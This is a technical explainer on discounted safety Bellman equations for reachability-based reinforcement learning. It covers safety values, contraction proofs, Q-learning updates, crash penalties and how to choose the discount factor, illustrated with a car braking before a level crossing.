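# Discounted safety Bellman equations for reachability-based reinforcement learning

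## Safety values and why ordinary Q-learning cannot compute them

A discounted safety Bellman equation is a rule for learning how close a controlled system, such as a car or a walking robot, will come to failure under the best possible control. It combines reachability analysis with reinforcement learning. Reachability analysis, a part of control theory, uses a model of the system to calculate the states from which a controller can still avoid failure. Reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and can handle systems far too large for those calculations. But most of its methods maximise a sum of rewards over time, and *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) called such sums unsuitable for reasoning about safety. Most later work builds on that paper's discounted equation, which modifies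 a simpler, undiscounted recursion to approximate a quantity called the safety value.

### Outside the failure set and already doomed

Suppose, for example, that a car is approaching a level crossing with the barriers down. Its *state* consists of the distance d from its front bumper to the stop line, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. The *control* is the brake, which can reduce the speed by 0 to 8 metres per second each second. The car cannot swerve or reverse. Its *safety margin* g is d, cut off at −50 and 50 to keep it bounded. The margin is positive before the line and negative past it. The states with a negative margin form the *failure set*, which the car must never enter.

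At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs v²/16 = 25 metres to stop under full braking. If it is 20 metres from the line at that speed, its margin is still +20, but even full braking will stop it 5 metres past the line. Ten metres earlier, it could have stopped with 5 metres to spare. The *safe set*, also called the viability kernel, consists of the states from which some control keeps the car out of the failure set forever. Here, those are the states where d is at least v²/16. In the lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac distinguishes the failure set from the "unsafe set", the states from which failure is inevitable. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, call such states doomed and give the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 mph.

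Margins in real applications take more work to build. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies swerves on slippery roads, where a car can miss the obstacle and still spin. It uses two measurements, the gap between rectangles drawn around the car and the obstacle, and how far the chassis is from losing lateral and yaw stability. The combined margin is a smooth approximation to the smaller of the two, with positive values meaning safe. This margin still describes only the present, so a state with a positive margin may become unsafe under later inputs.

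### The safety value and its recursion

The *safety value* V looks ahead. For each possible way of using the brake, note the lowest margin that the car will ever meet, then pick the way whose lowest margin is highest:

V(s) = max over controls of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(s_t) ], with s_0 = s.

For the car, V is d − v²/16, within the cut-offs. At 20 metres per second, V is 5 at a distance of 30 metres and −5 at 20 metres. The sign of V separates the safe set from the doomed states, and its size is the number of metres the car has to spare or overshoots by.

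Computing V from the definition would mean searching over endless sequences of controls. A recursion avoids that. The lowest margin over all times is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the lowest margin from the next step onwards. No control can change the margin now, so the choice of control affects only the second number. From the next state s′ the task is the same as before, and the best achievable result there is V(s′). Hence

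V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }.

At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, one second of full braking brings the car to 14 metres and 12 metres per second, where V = 14 − 9 = 5. One second of coasting brings it to 10 metres at the same speed, where V = 10 − 25 = −15. The recursion gives min{30, max(5, −15)} = 5, which matches the starting state's value of 30 − 25. A *backup* is a rule that updates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, and this recursion is the undiscounted safety backup. If the car follows a fixed policy, a rule that maps each state to a control, the maximum drops out and V becomes the lowest margin under that policy. Published formulas often look different because some papers count violations as positive, which swaps minimums and maximums. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert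 (2024), uses this convention.

Control theorists have long solved the continuous-time version under the name of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x, u) under control u, the value over a finite horizon T satisfies

0 = min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) }, with V(x, T) = g(x),

which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, state with the same sign convention. In words, V never exceeds the present margin, and wherever it is lower than the margin it stays constant along the best-controlled path. A solver lays a dense grid over the state space, starts from the margin at time T and works backwards. With 100 grid points per axis the car needs 10,000 points, while a system with six state variables needs a trillion. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of the method at about six dimensions, and Bansal, Chen and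 colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, had described its uses as mostly small-scale. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, want safety values for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. Ten grid points for each would already make 10³⁷, before counting any velocities. One alternative fits a neural network directly to the inequality above, though Lee and colleagues report that such training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The other takes the recursion to reinforcement learning.

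### How Q-learning finds a sum of rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent, the learning controller, receives a number called the reward at every step and tries to maximise the total. Later rewards usually count for less: the reward after t steps carries the weight γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. As van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, recount, Richard Bellman noticed in the 1950s that such totals obey a recursion. With r(s) for the reward in state s, the best achievable total is

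V(s) = r(s) + γ max over actions of V(s′).

*Value iteration* solves this equation by starting from any guess at V, using it to evaluate the right-hand side for every state, and taking the results as the new guess. It repeats this until the values stop changing. A function that the backup leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*, and V is a fixed point because it satisfies the equation.

The repetition works because this backup is a *contraction*. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D at any state. After one backup, the rewards cancel and the best next values differ by at most D, so multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γD. There is only one fixed point, because two would stay the same distance apart after a backup. Every starting guess converges to it, with the largest error shrinking by at least a factor of γ per sweep. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 1 within 22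 sweeps.

Value iteration needs a model that supplies s′ for every state and action. Q-learning does without one. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, the total that follows if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each observed step from s to s′ moves that number part of the way, by a learning rate α, towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r(s) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

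Q-learning uses the same backup as its target, but computes it from one sample instead of a model. The table converges to the fixed point under standard conditions on the learning rate, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The usual proof relies on the backup being a contraction. For large systems, a neural network replaces the table and the proof no longer covers the whole procedure, but the network still has one well-defined function to fit.

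### Trading the sum for a minimum

Using the safety margin as the reward in ordinary Q-learning gives the wrong answer, because the algorithm adds up rewards and a large margin at one moment can offset a failure at another. A drive with margins 30, 30, −1 and 30 has a total of 89, and a drive with margins of 5 throughout has a total of 20, so the drive that crossed the line scores higher. Taking the minimum instead gives −1 for the first drive and 5 for the second, because large margins at other moments cannot make up for the −1.

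A sum of rewards can still carry safety information if the rewards are chosen for that purpose. Suppose every state outside the failure set has zero cost and every state inside it has a positive cost. The total cost is then zero exactly when the car never fails. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related continuous-time result, in which the sign of an accumulated cost identifies the states that can reach a given set. Additive methods can therefore sometimes find a safe set, but they lose the margin, since an accumulated cost does not measure how near the car came to the failure set. In the simple version above, discounting also makes distant failures hard to detect. With γ = 0.99, a single unit of cost 500 steps ahead adds about 0.007 to the total, and a neural network would have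 to distinguish that from zero.

Another workaround is to enlarge the state. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) adds the lowest margin so far as an extra state variable. The first reward is the first margin, and each later reward is the change in the running minimum, which is zero or negative. Margins of 30, 12, 5 and 9 give rewards of 30, −18, −7 and 0, which add up to the minimum, 5. Ordinary Q-learning then applies to episodes of finite length. In the paper's lunar-lander experiments, agents penalized for their peak speed found better trade-offs between peak speed and reward than agents penalized for the sum of squared speeds. However, the method adds a dimension to the state and requires an undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.9, the same rewards add up to about 8.1 instead of 5. The method therefore doesn't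 solve the convergence problem for tasks with no natural end.

### One equation with many solutions

The remaining option is to keep the original state and replace the additive backup with the safety backup. The target for Q(s, a) becomes min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }, and nothing else in the algorithm changes.

Without a discount, this backup is not a contraction. Taking the minimum with the margin g(s) never increases the difference between two value estimates, but it may not reduce it either, because the minimum leaves both estimates unchanged when they are below g(s). *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves contraction for an analogous backup that uses a maximum, and there too the shrinking comes entirely from the discount factor.

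The failure to contract matters because the equation has infinitely many solutions. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that every constant below the lowest margin is a fixed point. Suppose V equals −60 everywhere and no margin is lower than −50. The best next value is then −60, the minimum of g(s) and −60 is −60, and the backup returns the same V. Under this solution every state counts as doomed, even one in which the car is parked.

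Two states are enough to show the effect. In state A the car stands 5 metres before the line, and it can either stay there or roll forward into state B. In state B it stands 3 metres past the line and cannot leave. The margins are g(A) = 5 and g(B) = −3, and these are also the true safety values, since a car in A can simply stay. The backup reads

V(A) = min{ 5, max(V(A), V(B)) } and V(B) = min{ −3, V(B) }.

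| Starting guess (A, B) | After one sweep | After any further sweeps | Label for the parked car in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 5, −3 | 5, −3 | safe, 5 m to spare (correct) |
| 5, −3 (the margins) | 5, −3 | 5, −3 | safe, 5 m to spare (correct) |
| 0, 0 | 0, −3 | 0, −3 | on the edge of failure |
| −2, −2 | −2, −3 | −2, −3 | doomed |
| −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | doomed |

With the margins as rewards and γ = 0.9, the additive backup converges to 50 for A and −30 for B from all five starting guesses. These values do not depend on the starting guess, although they do not measure safety.

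More data does not help the safety backup. When the estimates for A and B are both −10, the target equals the current estimate for every possible observation, so Q-learning never corrects them. In the fourth row, B has the right value but A still has the wrong sign, which is perhaps more troubling.

No bounded solution W can exceed the true safety value V. The recursion makes W(s) at most g(s), and also at most the value of W at the best next state, meaning the one where W is highest. If we keep moving to the best next state, W(s) is at most every margin along the way, so it cannot exceed the best achievable minimum, which is V(s). An exact backup that has settled on a wrong solution can therefore produce false failures but never false successes. Castellano and colleagues prove a related result for critics that output only safe or unsafe. Apart from the solution that marks everything unsafe,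 each fixed point marks as safe a region in which the controller can stay forever, though not always the whole safe set. A critic stuck at a constant is still useless for control, because it gives braking and accelerating the same value.

A grid solver avoids the problem by starting from V = g, as Akametalu and colleagues do. After k sweeps, it holds the best achievable minimum margin over the next k steps, which falls towards the true value as k grows. A neural network could start from the margin too, but fitting errors would move its estimates away from these values. Suppose an error lowers the estimate for state A from 5 to 4. The next backup gives min{5, max(4, −3)} = 4, so the estimate stays one metre too low. The next sweep would correct an estimate above 5, but any value between −3 and 5 persists. Castellano and colleagues accept the non-contractive backup and train their network with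 states known in advance to be safe, which they found helped to stop it collapsing into the all-unsafe solution. This method requires such states, and they tested it only on an inverted pendulum.

Most work since 2018 has instead added a discount factor to the recursion, which restores the contraction. A contraction also lets the solution for one system serve as the starting guess for a similar one. However, discounting makes the computed values less accurate. Castellano and colleagues object that an approximately safe set need not be safe at all, and in the level-crossing example an error of a few metres in V is enough to classify a doomed state as safe. The recursion therefore needs to converge from any starting guess while keeping the answer close enough to the true safety value for its sign to be useful.

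## Writing the discounted backup for staying safe

Akametalu and colleagues published the first discounted recursion for the safety value in 2018, and a journal version followed in 2024. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues introduced the form that most later work uses. Both forms weight the future by γ and converge from any starting guess, but they use the remaining weight, 1 − γ, differently.

### The 2018 form: discounting from the upper bound

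Discounting margins like rewards, by multiplying the margin t steps ahead by γ^t, and then taking the minimum gives the wrong result when margins are positive. With γ = 0.9, a car parked 5 metres before the line has discounted margins of 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on. These shrink towards 0, so the value is 0, the same as for a car parked 40 metres away. The most distant moments determine the value, although discounting should make them matter less. Larger terms matter less in a minimum, so the discounted quantity has to rise over time, which happens only if it is never positive.

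Akametalu and colleagues solve this by subtracting an upper bound L from the margin before discounting, and adding it back at the end:

Z(s) = L + max over controls of [ min over t ≥ 0 of γ^t (g(s_t) − L) ], with s_0 = s.

In the level-crossing example, L is the cut-off, 50. The parked car's shifted margin is −45, and the later terms (−40.5, −36.45 and so on) are all larger, so Z = 50 − 45 = 5, the correct value.

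Discounting can overstate the safety value. For example, a car starts with a margin of 30 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. Under full braking in one-second steps, its margins are 30, 14, 6 and then 5 metres forever, so its true safety value is 5. With γ = 0.9, the discounted terms, after adding L back, are 30, 17.6, 14.4 and 17.2, and they rise from there. Z is the smallest of these terms, 14.4.

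Writing U for Z − L gives the backup

U(s) = min{ g(s) − L, γ max over actions of U(s′) }.

The matching Hamilton-Jacobi equation comes from shrinking the time step. If a step lasts Δt, then γ = exp(−λΔt), where λ is the discount rate. As Δt goes to zero, the backup becomes

0 = min{ g(x) − L − U(x), max over u of ∇U · f(x, u) − λU(x) }.

This equation replaces the time derivative in the finite-horizon equation with the term −λU. Wherever U lies below the shifted margin, it changes at the rate λU along the best-controlled path. Since U is negative there, it falls exponentially until it meets the shifted margin, at the moment that sets the minimum. Akametalu and colleagues prove that U is the equation's only viscosity solution, the standard kind of generalised solution for functions with kinks. Their version also includes a disturbance that works against the control, which the formulas above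 omit.

The solution is also continuous. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the undiscounted infinite-horizon value need not be. Two neighbouring states can lead to nearly the same motion for a very long time before one path enters the failure set and the other does not. Discounting reduces the effect of such late differences on the value.

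### The 2019 form: mixing in the present margin

Fisac and colleagues' equation needs no upper bound:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }.

This is the discounted safety Bellman equation. The braking car's values are easiest to compute backwards. At rest, 5 metres before the line, the value is 5. One step earlier, the margin is 6 and the value is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1. The step before that has a margin of 14 and a value of 1.4 + 0.9 × 5.1 = 5.99. At the start, the value is 3 + 0.9 × 5.99 = 8.39, which is still too high but much closer to 5 than the 14.4 from the 2018 form.

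Some algebra shows why. Adding L back into the 2018 backup, and moving the first term of the 2019 backup inside the minimum, gives two equations of the same shape:

2018: Z(s) = min{ g(s), (1 − γ) L + γ max Z(s′) }

2019: V(s) = min{ g(s), (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max V(s′) }

The 2018 form blends the future value with L, the best margin possible at any state, and the 2019 form blends it with g(s), the margin at the current state. Since g(s) never exceeds L, the 2019 value never exceeds the 2018 value at the same γ. Neither can fall below the true safety value. The continuous-time equations differ in the same way. The discount term is λ(L − Z) in the equation written for Z, and λ(g − V) in the equation that Wang and colleagues give for a fixed policy.

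The choice between the two forms can change whether a state is labelled safe. If the car starts 20 metres from the line at the same speed, it cannot avoid crossing, and the true value is −5. At γ = 0.9, the 2019 form gives −1.6, which correctly labels the state unsafe, while the 2018 form gives +6.3, which labels it safe. A larger γ would correct the 2018 form's label, and the 2019 form also mislabels some other unsafe states as safe.

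### Why the 2019 backup contracts

Let V and W be any two bounded guesses, let D be the largest difference between them at any state, and write BV and BW for the results of one 2019 backup. At any state s:

1. The term (1 − γ) g(s) is the same in both results and cancels, so (BV)(s) − (BW)(s) = γ [ min{g(s), max V(s′)} − min{g(s), max W(s′)} ].
2. Capping two numbers at the same ceiling cannot move them further apart: |min{g, x} − min{g, y}| ≤ |x − y|.
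3. The two maximums differ by at most D. Take the action that is best under V. At the state it leads to, W is lower than V by at most D, and the maximum of W is at least as high as W there. So max W is at least max V − D, and the same argument works with V and W exchanged.
4. Together, |(BV)(s) − (BW)(s)| ≤ γD. This holds at every state, so one backup shrinks the largest difference by at least a factor of γ.

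The discounted backup converges in the earlier two-state example. State A is the car parked 5 metres before the line, and state B is the car stuck 3 metres past it. The undiscounted backup stayed stuck at the starting guess of −10 for both. With γ = 0.9, the errors start at 15 for A and 7 for B and shrink by a tenth per sweep. A's estimate turns positive on the eleventh sweep and approaches 5, while B's approaches −3. The discounted values equal the exact ones here because the car doesn't move, so its margin never changes.

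Jiang and colleagues prove the same property for the action values they use in emergency swerves. The 2018 backup is a contraction by nearly the same argument, with g(s) − L as the fixed ceiling.

Because the backup is a contraction, the distance from any guess to the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change that one backup makes to that guess. Akametalu and colleagues suggest choosing between two starting guesses by applying one backup to each and keeping the one with the smaller bound.

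The bound weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. Wang and colleagues train a critic for a small racing car with γ = 0.9995, where the factor is 2,000. If the largest change is 0.001, the bound guarantees only that the values are within 2 of the fixed point, on a track that fits into 6 metres by 4. Cutting an initial error to a tenth can take about 4,600 sweeps. These are worst cases, and information about a nearby wall usually arrives much sooner, but the theorem guarantees little at the discounts people use.

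### The Q-learning update and when it converges

For Q-learning the only change is in the target. After a step from s to s′ under action a, the learner sets

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) } − Q(s, a) ].

The value of a state is its highest Q, and the safest action is the one that attains it.

With finitely many states and actions, bounded margins and γ below 1, the table converges with probability 1 to the unique fixed point if the learner updates every state-action pair infinitely often and chooses suitable learning rates. For each pair, the rates must have an infinite sum and their squares a finite sum, as with α = 1/n on the n-th visit. The infinite sum lets the updates undo any initial error, however large, and the finite sum of squares lets noise average out. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding theorem for problems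 that also have a goal to reach in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*.

In a deterministic system the targets have no noise, so even α = 1 works. Coverage is the harder condition to meet in practice. The state-action pairs the learner must try include accelerating towards the barrier from 10 metres away, so it has to crash repeatedly and from many states. This is one reason people train safety critics in simulators.

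Fisac and colleagues compared Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions. They then moved on to neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and to systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

### Is 1 − γ the chance that the episode ends?

Hsu et al. and Wang et al. both interpret the discount as a probability. At each step the episode continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1 − γ. If it ends at s, only the present margin counts, which gives the term (1 − γ) g(s). If it continues, the result is the smaller of the present margin and whatever comes later, which gives the rest of the backup.

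It would be natural to conclude that V is the expected lowest margin before a random end. A three-state example shows that it isn't. The system passes through margins of 0 and 1 and then stays at −3 forever, and γ is 0.5. Working backwards, the last state has the value −3. The middle state has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × min{1, −3} = −1, and the first has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × min{0, −1} = −0.5. The possible endings, seen from the first state, are these:

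| Episode ends in | Probability | Lowest margin met | Margin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first state | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| the second state | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| the third state | 0.25 | −3 | −3 |
| Average | | −0.75 | −0.5 |

The expected lowest margin is −0.75, and the fixed point is −0.5. They differ because the backup averages the outcomes before taking the minimum. From the second state onwards, the outcome is 1 or −3 with equal probability, so the average is −1. The minimum of 0 and −1 is −1, and multiplying by 0.5 gives the fixed point, −0.5. Taking the minimum with 0 for each outcome first gives 0 and −3, which average −1.5, and multiplying by 0.5 gives the expected lowest margin, −0.75.

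The minimum is concave, so min{g, E[X]} is at least E[min{g, X}] for any random X. Applying this inequality at every step along a path shows that the fixed point is an upper bound on the expected minimum under random stopping. The bound holds under any policy, including the best one.

The last column of the table suggests what V does measure. For a fixed policy, unrolling the recursion gives

V(s_0) = lowest, over all k, of [ (1 − γ)(g(s_0) + γ g(s_1) + … + γ^(k−1) g(s_{k−1})) + γ^k g(s_k) ].

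Wang and colleagues give the continuous-time version, with an exponentially weighted average in place of the sum. Each bracket is the expected margin when the episode ends, either by chance or at step k, whichever comes first. So V is the expected final margin when an opponent can also stop the episode and picks the worst step to do so. In the example, the opponent waits for the −3 and risks the episode ending earlier at 1.

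The two readings agree for the car at the level crossing. Its distance to the line never increases, so the final margin is also the lowest so far, and both readings give 8.39. They differ when a system can come close to failure and then recover, as a drone does when it passes a tree.

Researchers disagree about how well the random-stopping interpretation justifies the equation. Hsu and colleagues describe their own discounting, which they build on the same interpretation, as principled. Solanki and colleagues write that the 2019 operator inserts discounting "ad hoc". In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) object that some discounted forms gain their contraction by changing what reachability means. The example partly supports the critics. Random stopping explains where each term comes from, but anyone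 who reads a discounted value as an expected worst case will be too optimistic.

In λ-Reachability, Chen and colleagues build an operator directly on the expected minimum. They draw a random number of steps n, with probability (1 − λ)λ^(n−1), and take the lowest margin over those steps. With probability δ^n, they also include the learned value of the state reached after n steps. With δ = 0 and λ = 0.5, this gives exactly −0.75 in the example. With a larger δ, the estimate also accounts for what happens after the n steps. The operator is a contraction whenever δ < 1, so they can raise λ towards 1 for accuracy and keep the contraction, whereas in the 2019 equation γ controls both.

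### What contraction bought on a grid

Akametalu and colleagues tested the 2018 form on problems small enough to solve on a grid. The first was a double integrator, a point on a line whose acceleration the controller sets between −2 and 2. The controller had to keep the position between 0 and 4 and the speed between −3 and 3, on a grid of 161 by 161 points. With λ = 0.1, value iteration from a guess of zero everywhere came within 0.0003 of the solution reached from the standard start. Undiscounted iteration from zero failed because the undiscounted backup can't raise any estimate above 0 if none starts there, so no state gets a positive safety margin.

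The discounted half of the test may have been easy. If the zeros were values of U, the first sweep turned them into g − L, the standard starting point. Starting Z at zero would have been a harder test, though the contraction proof covers both cases.

Being free to choose the start also saves time when the model changes. The same paper solved each problem for a nominal model, altered the model, and then solved it again from the standard start and from the old solution, a *warm start*. The second problem was a pursuit game with three state variables, in which one vehicle tries to stay out of another's reach. These are the times on the finest grids, on a 2016 laptop:

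| Problem | Change to the model | Standard start | Warm start | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | acceleration limit raised from 2 to 4 | 2.73 s | 2.30 s | 16% |
| Double integrator | acceleration limit cut from 2 to 1 | 1.26 s | 1.12 s | 11% |
| Pursuit game | evader's turning limit raised from 1 to 1.5 | 417 s | 309 s | 26% |
| Pursuit game | pursuer's turning limit raised from 1 to 1.5 | 301 s | 297 s | 1% |

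The contraction matters most in the first and third rows. A stronger controller has higher safety values, so the old solution starts too low. The undiscounted backup can raise an estimate that is too low only when a state reachable in one step has a higher estimate, so it may still reach the right values but isn't guaranteed to. In the other two rows the old solution starts too high, and undiscounted iteration would also have worked.

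Because the iteration can start from any initial values, it can also solve a coarse grid first and use the result to start a fine one. On the double integrator, this cut the time from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. On the pursuit game, it saved 11% with 40 points per axis but less than 1% with 80, so the gain nearly disappeared where the computation took longest. Contraction also allows policy iteration, which evaluates one policy fully before improving it. With 500 possible actions, policy iteration took 326 seconds, compared with 65 for value iteration. Building matrices took all but 10 of the 326 seconds, which the paper attributes to its data structure.

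None of these savings is dramatic, and the larger benefit was for learning.

### The alternative: a penalty for crashing

Many reinforcement learning projects use a much simpler way to discourage failure. They keep the ordinary sum of rewards and subtract a large penalty p when the system enters the failure set. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study when this is enough to ensure safety. They assume that rewards are bounded and that failure ends the run, so the penalty applies at most once, with weight γ^T if the failure comes after T steps. They prove that there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal controller is safe from every state in the safe set, and also optimal for the task among safe controllers.

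A rough calculation shows what the size depends on. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Staying safe earns at least r_min/(1 − γ) in total. If leaving the safe set leads to failure within T steps, then leaving earns at most r_max/(1 − γ) − pγ^T. Staying is therefore better whenever

p > (r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ) γ^T).

If T is also at least as long as any doomed state can last, the value function under such a penalty identifies the safe set too. States with a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) are safe, and all others are doomed.

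At the level crossing, a car travelling at up to 20 metres per second that can no longer stop will cross the line within 2.5 seconds, or about 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 130 is enough. If failure could take 500 steps, as with a slow leak or a draining battery, the same formula gives a penalty of about 15,000.

The formula requires T, the longest time between the point of no return and the failure itself, and knowing T means already knowing a good deal about the safe set. Massiani and colleagues say that computing the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible because it depends on the discount, the rewards and the dynamics together. The designer therefore has to guess the penalty, and guess again after changing the reward.

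Setting the penalty higher than necessary is safe in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can cause poor exploration and ill-conditioned numerical problems in training. A network that must fit values near −15,000 will have difficulty learning the differences of 1 or less that separate a good action from a mediocre one. Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest penalty that still works, and mention augmented Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty during the optimisation. Penalties often do well in practice despite these problems. The paper cites a benchmark on the Safety Gym tasks in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed a dedicated constrained algorithm.

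The safety backup has no crash penalty to set. Multiplying every margin by 10 multiplies every value by 10 and leaves the signs unchanged. Because the task reward does not enter the equation, the same critic can be used for a delivery run and a race. The backup still needs a well-designed margin and a discount close enough to 1, and it only learns how to stay safe. Training with a crash penalty produces a single controller that both performs the task and avoids crashes, so it may well be the better choice for someone who wants a working controller and doesn't need a map of the safe set.

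## Choosing the discount factor

When γ is below 1, the discounted equation gives values that are either correct or too high. The error grows with the distance to the failure, so γ determines how early a critic can detect that failure is unavoidable. Raising γ reduces the error but slows training.

### Why the values are too high

Write NW(s) for min{ g(s), max over actions of W(s′) }, the result of the undiscounted safety backup. The 2019 backup then becomes

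B_γ W = g − γ (g − NW).

The bracket is never negative because NW cannot exceed g, so increasing γ never increases the result. The backup also preserves order, since increasing W never decreases the result.

Let γ < γ′, and let V′ be the value at γ′, or the true safety value if γ′ = 1. Then V′ = g − γ′(g − NV′). Backing up V′ with the smaller γ subtracts no more from g, so B_γ V′ ≥ V′. Because the backup preserves order, applying it repeatedly gives a nondecreasing sequence. B_γ is a contraction, so this sequence converges to its fixed point V_γ, and therefore V_γ ≥ V′.

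Setting γ′ = 1 proves that the discounted value is never below the true one, and taking both discounts below 1 proves that the value never increases as γ rises. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* that the backup still preserves order and contracts when an adversary chooses the disturbance, so the argument also applies in that case.

The states with V_γ ≥ 0 therefore include the whole safe set and usually some doomed states as well. Some papers call discounted reachability "conservative", which is wrong for this problem but right for tasks that also have a goal to reach, where the bias is in the opposite direction. Hsu and colleagues explicitly contrast their guarantee for such tasks with the safety-only equation. Akametalu and colleagues do describe an under-approximation, but it is of the set of doomed states, which makes the safe set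 too large.

A short example shows the size of the error. The system's safety margin falls from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, then stays at −1, whatever the controller does.

| Margin now | True value | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 0.249 | −0.862 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.168 | −0.911 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.520 | −0.950 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.800 | −0.980 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At γ = 0.9, the first state is labeled safe even though failure is unavoidable and four steps away. The label becomes correct once γ exceeds about 0.922. Even at γ = 0.99, the first state's value is still off by 0.14, which matters if the value is used as a distance to failure.

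### When the limit gives the true value

For a fixed path, V_γ converges to the true value as γ approaches 1. In the unrolled form of the equation, V_γ is the minimum over k of weighted averages of the margins. The k-th average gives g(s_k) the weight γ^k and divides the rest among the earlier margins. As γ approaches 1 with k fixed, the weight on the earlier margins goes to zero and the average approaches g(s_k). The limit of V_γ is therefore no higher than any margin on the path. It is also no lower than the smallest margin, so it equals the smallest margin, which is the true value.

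When a controller can choose among paths, convergence needs a further condition. Li and colleagues state the result for finitely many states and actions. There are then finitely many fixed policies to compare, so the best discounted value converges to the best true value as γ approaches 1. Each doomed state gets the right label once γ is high enough, and since there are finitely many of them, some γ below 1 labels every state correctly.

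With infinitely many options, the discounted value may not converge to the true value as γ approaches 1. Suppose the controller can pick any whole number n, and the margin then stays at 1 for n steps and at −1 forever after. Every choice ends in failure, so the true value is −1. The discounted value of choosing n is 1 − 2γ^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. The supremum over all choices is therefore 1 for every γ below 1, so it does not converge to −1 as γ approaches 1.

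Bounded control inputs usually rule this out. If the control set is closed and bounded, and the dynamics and the margin are continuous, then a sequence of motions that fail later and later has a limiting motion that never fails and that the controller can produce. A fixed upper bound on the time to failure also rules it out.

Papers that use the discounted value often rely on the limit γ → 1 without specifying how close to 1 is close enough. Li and colleagues prove convergence, then assume γ is close enough to 1 for the fixed points to represent the true values. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which trains diffusion policies under safety constraints, justifies its discounted critic by the same limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) determines a policy's safe set from the sign of the discounted value "under γ → 1" and notes that this set lies inside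 the largest possible safe set. With γ = 0.99, however, states with a positive value may lie outside that largest set.

### How far ahead the critic sees a failure

Suppose the margin stays at m until the system fails, and then stays at −d. One step before the failure the value is (1 − γ)m − γd, and each earlier step mixes in a little more of m. The value k steps before the failure is

V = m − γ^k (m + d).

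It is negative, and the label correct, as long as

k < ln(1 + d/m) / ln(1/γ).

This is the detection horizon, and its numerator is ln 2, about 0.69, when m = d. Chen and colleagues run their humanoid's control policies at 50 steps per second on hardware, while a slower vehicle might use 10.

| γ | Horizon in steps, m = d | At 50 steps per second | At 10 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.12 s | 0.6 s |
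| 0.99 | 68 | 1.4 s | 6.8 s |
| 0.999 | 692 | 14 s | 69 s |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 139 s | 693 s |

Solving the inequality for γ shows that γ must exceed (m/(m + d))^(1/k). Recognising a fall three seconds ahead at 50 steps per second means k = 150, so with m = d the discount factor must exceed about 0.9954. Real margins are rarely constant, so this bound is only a starting point, but it is a better one than copying γ = 0.99 from another project.

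Copying γ is especially risky when the time step differs, because a shorter step needs a higher γ to keep the same discount per second. The car in the earlier example, 20 metres from the stop line at 20 metres per second, cannot stop in time. With one-second steps, γ = 0.9 gave it a value of −1.6, which is correctly unsafe. With steps of a tenth of a second, the same γ gives about +8.3, which wrongly classes the car as safe by a wide margin. Raising γ to the tenth root of 0.9, about 0.9895, restores the discount per second and lowers the value to about −2.8.

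The horizon also depends on the margin function through the ratio d/m. At γ = 0.99, a system gets only 9 steps of warning when its margin is ten times the depth of its coming failure, and 238 steps when its margin is a tenth of that depth. A margin function that reaches 50 metres in open space but only −1 in a collision is therefore a poor choice for a discounted critic.

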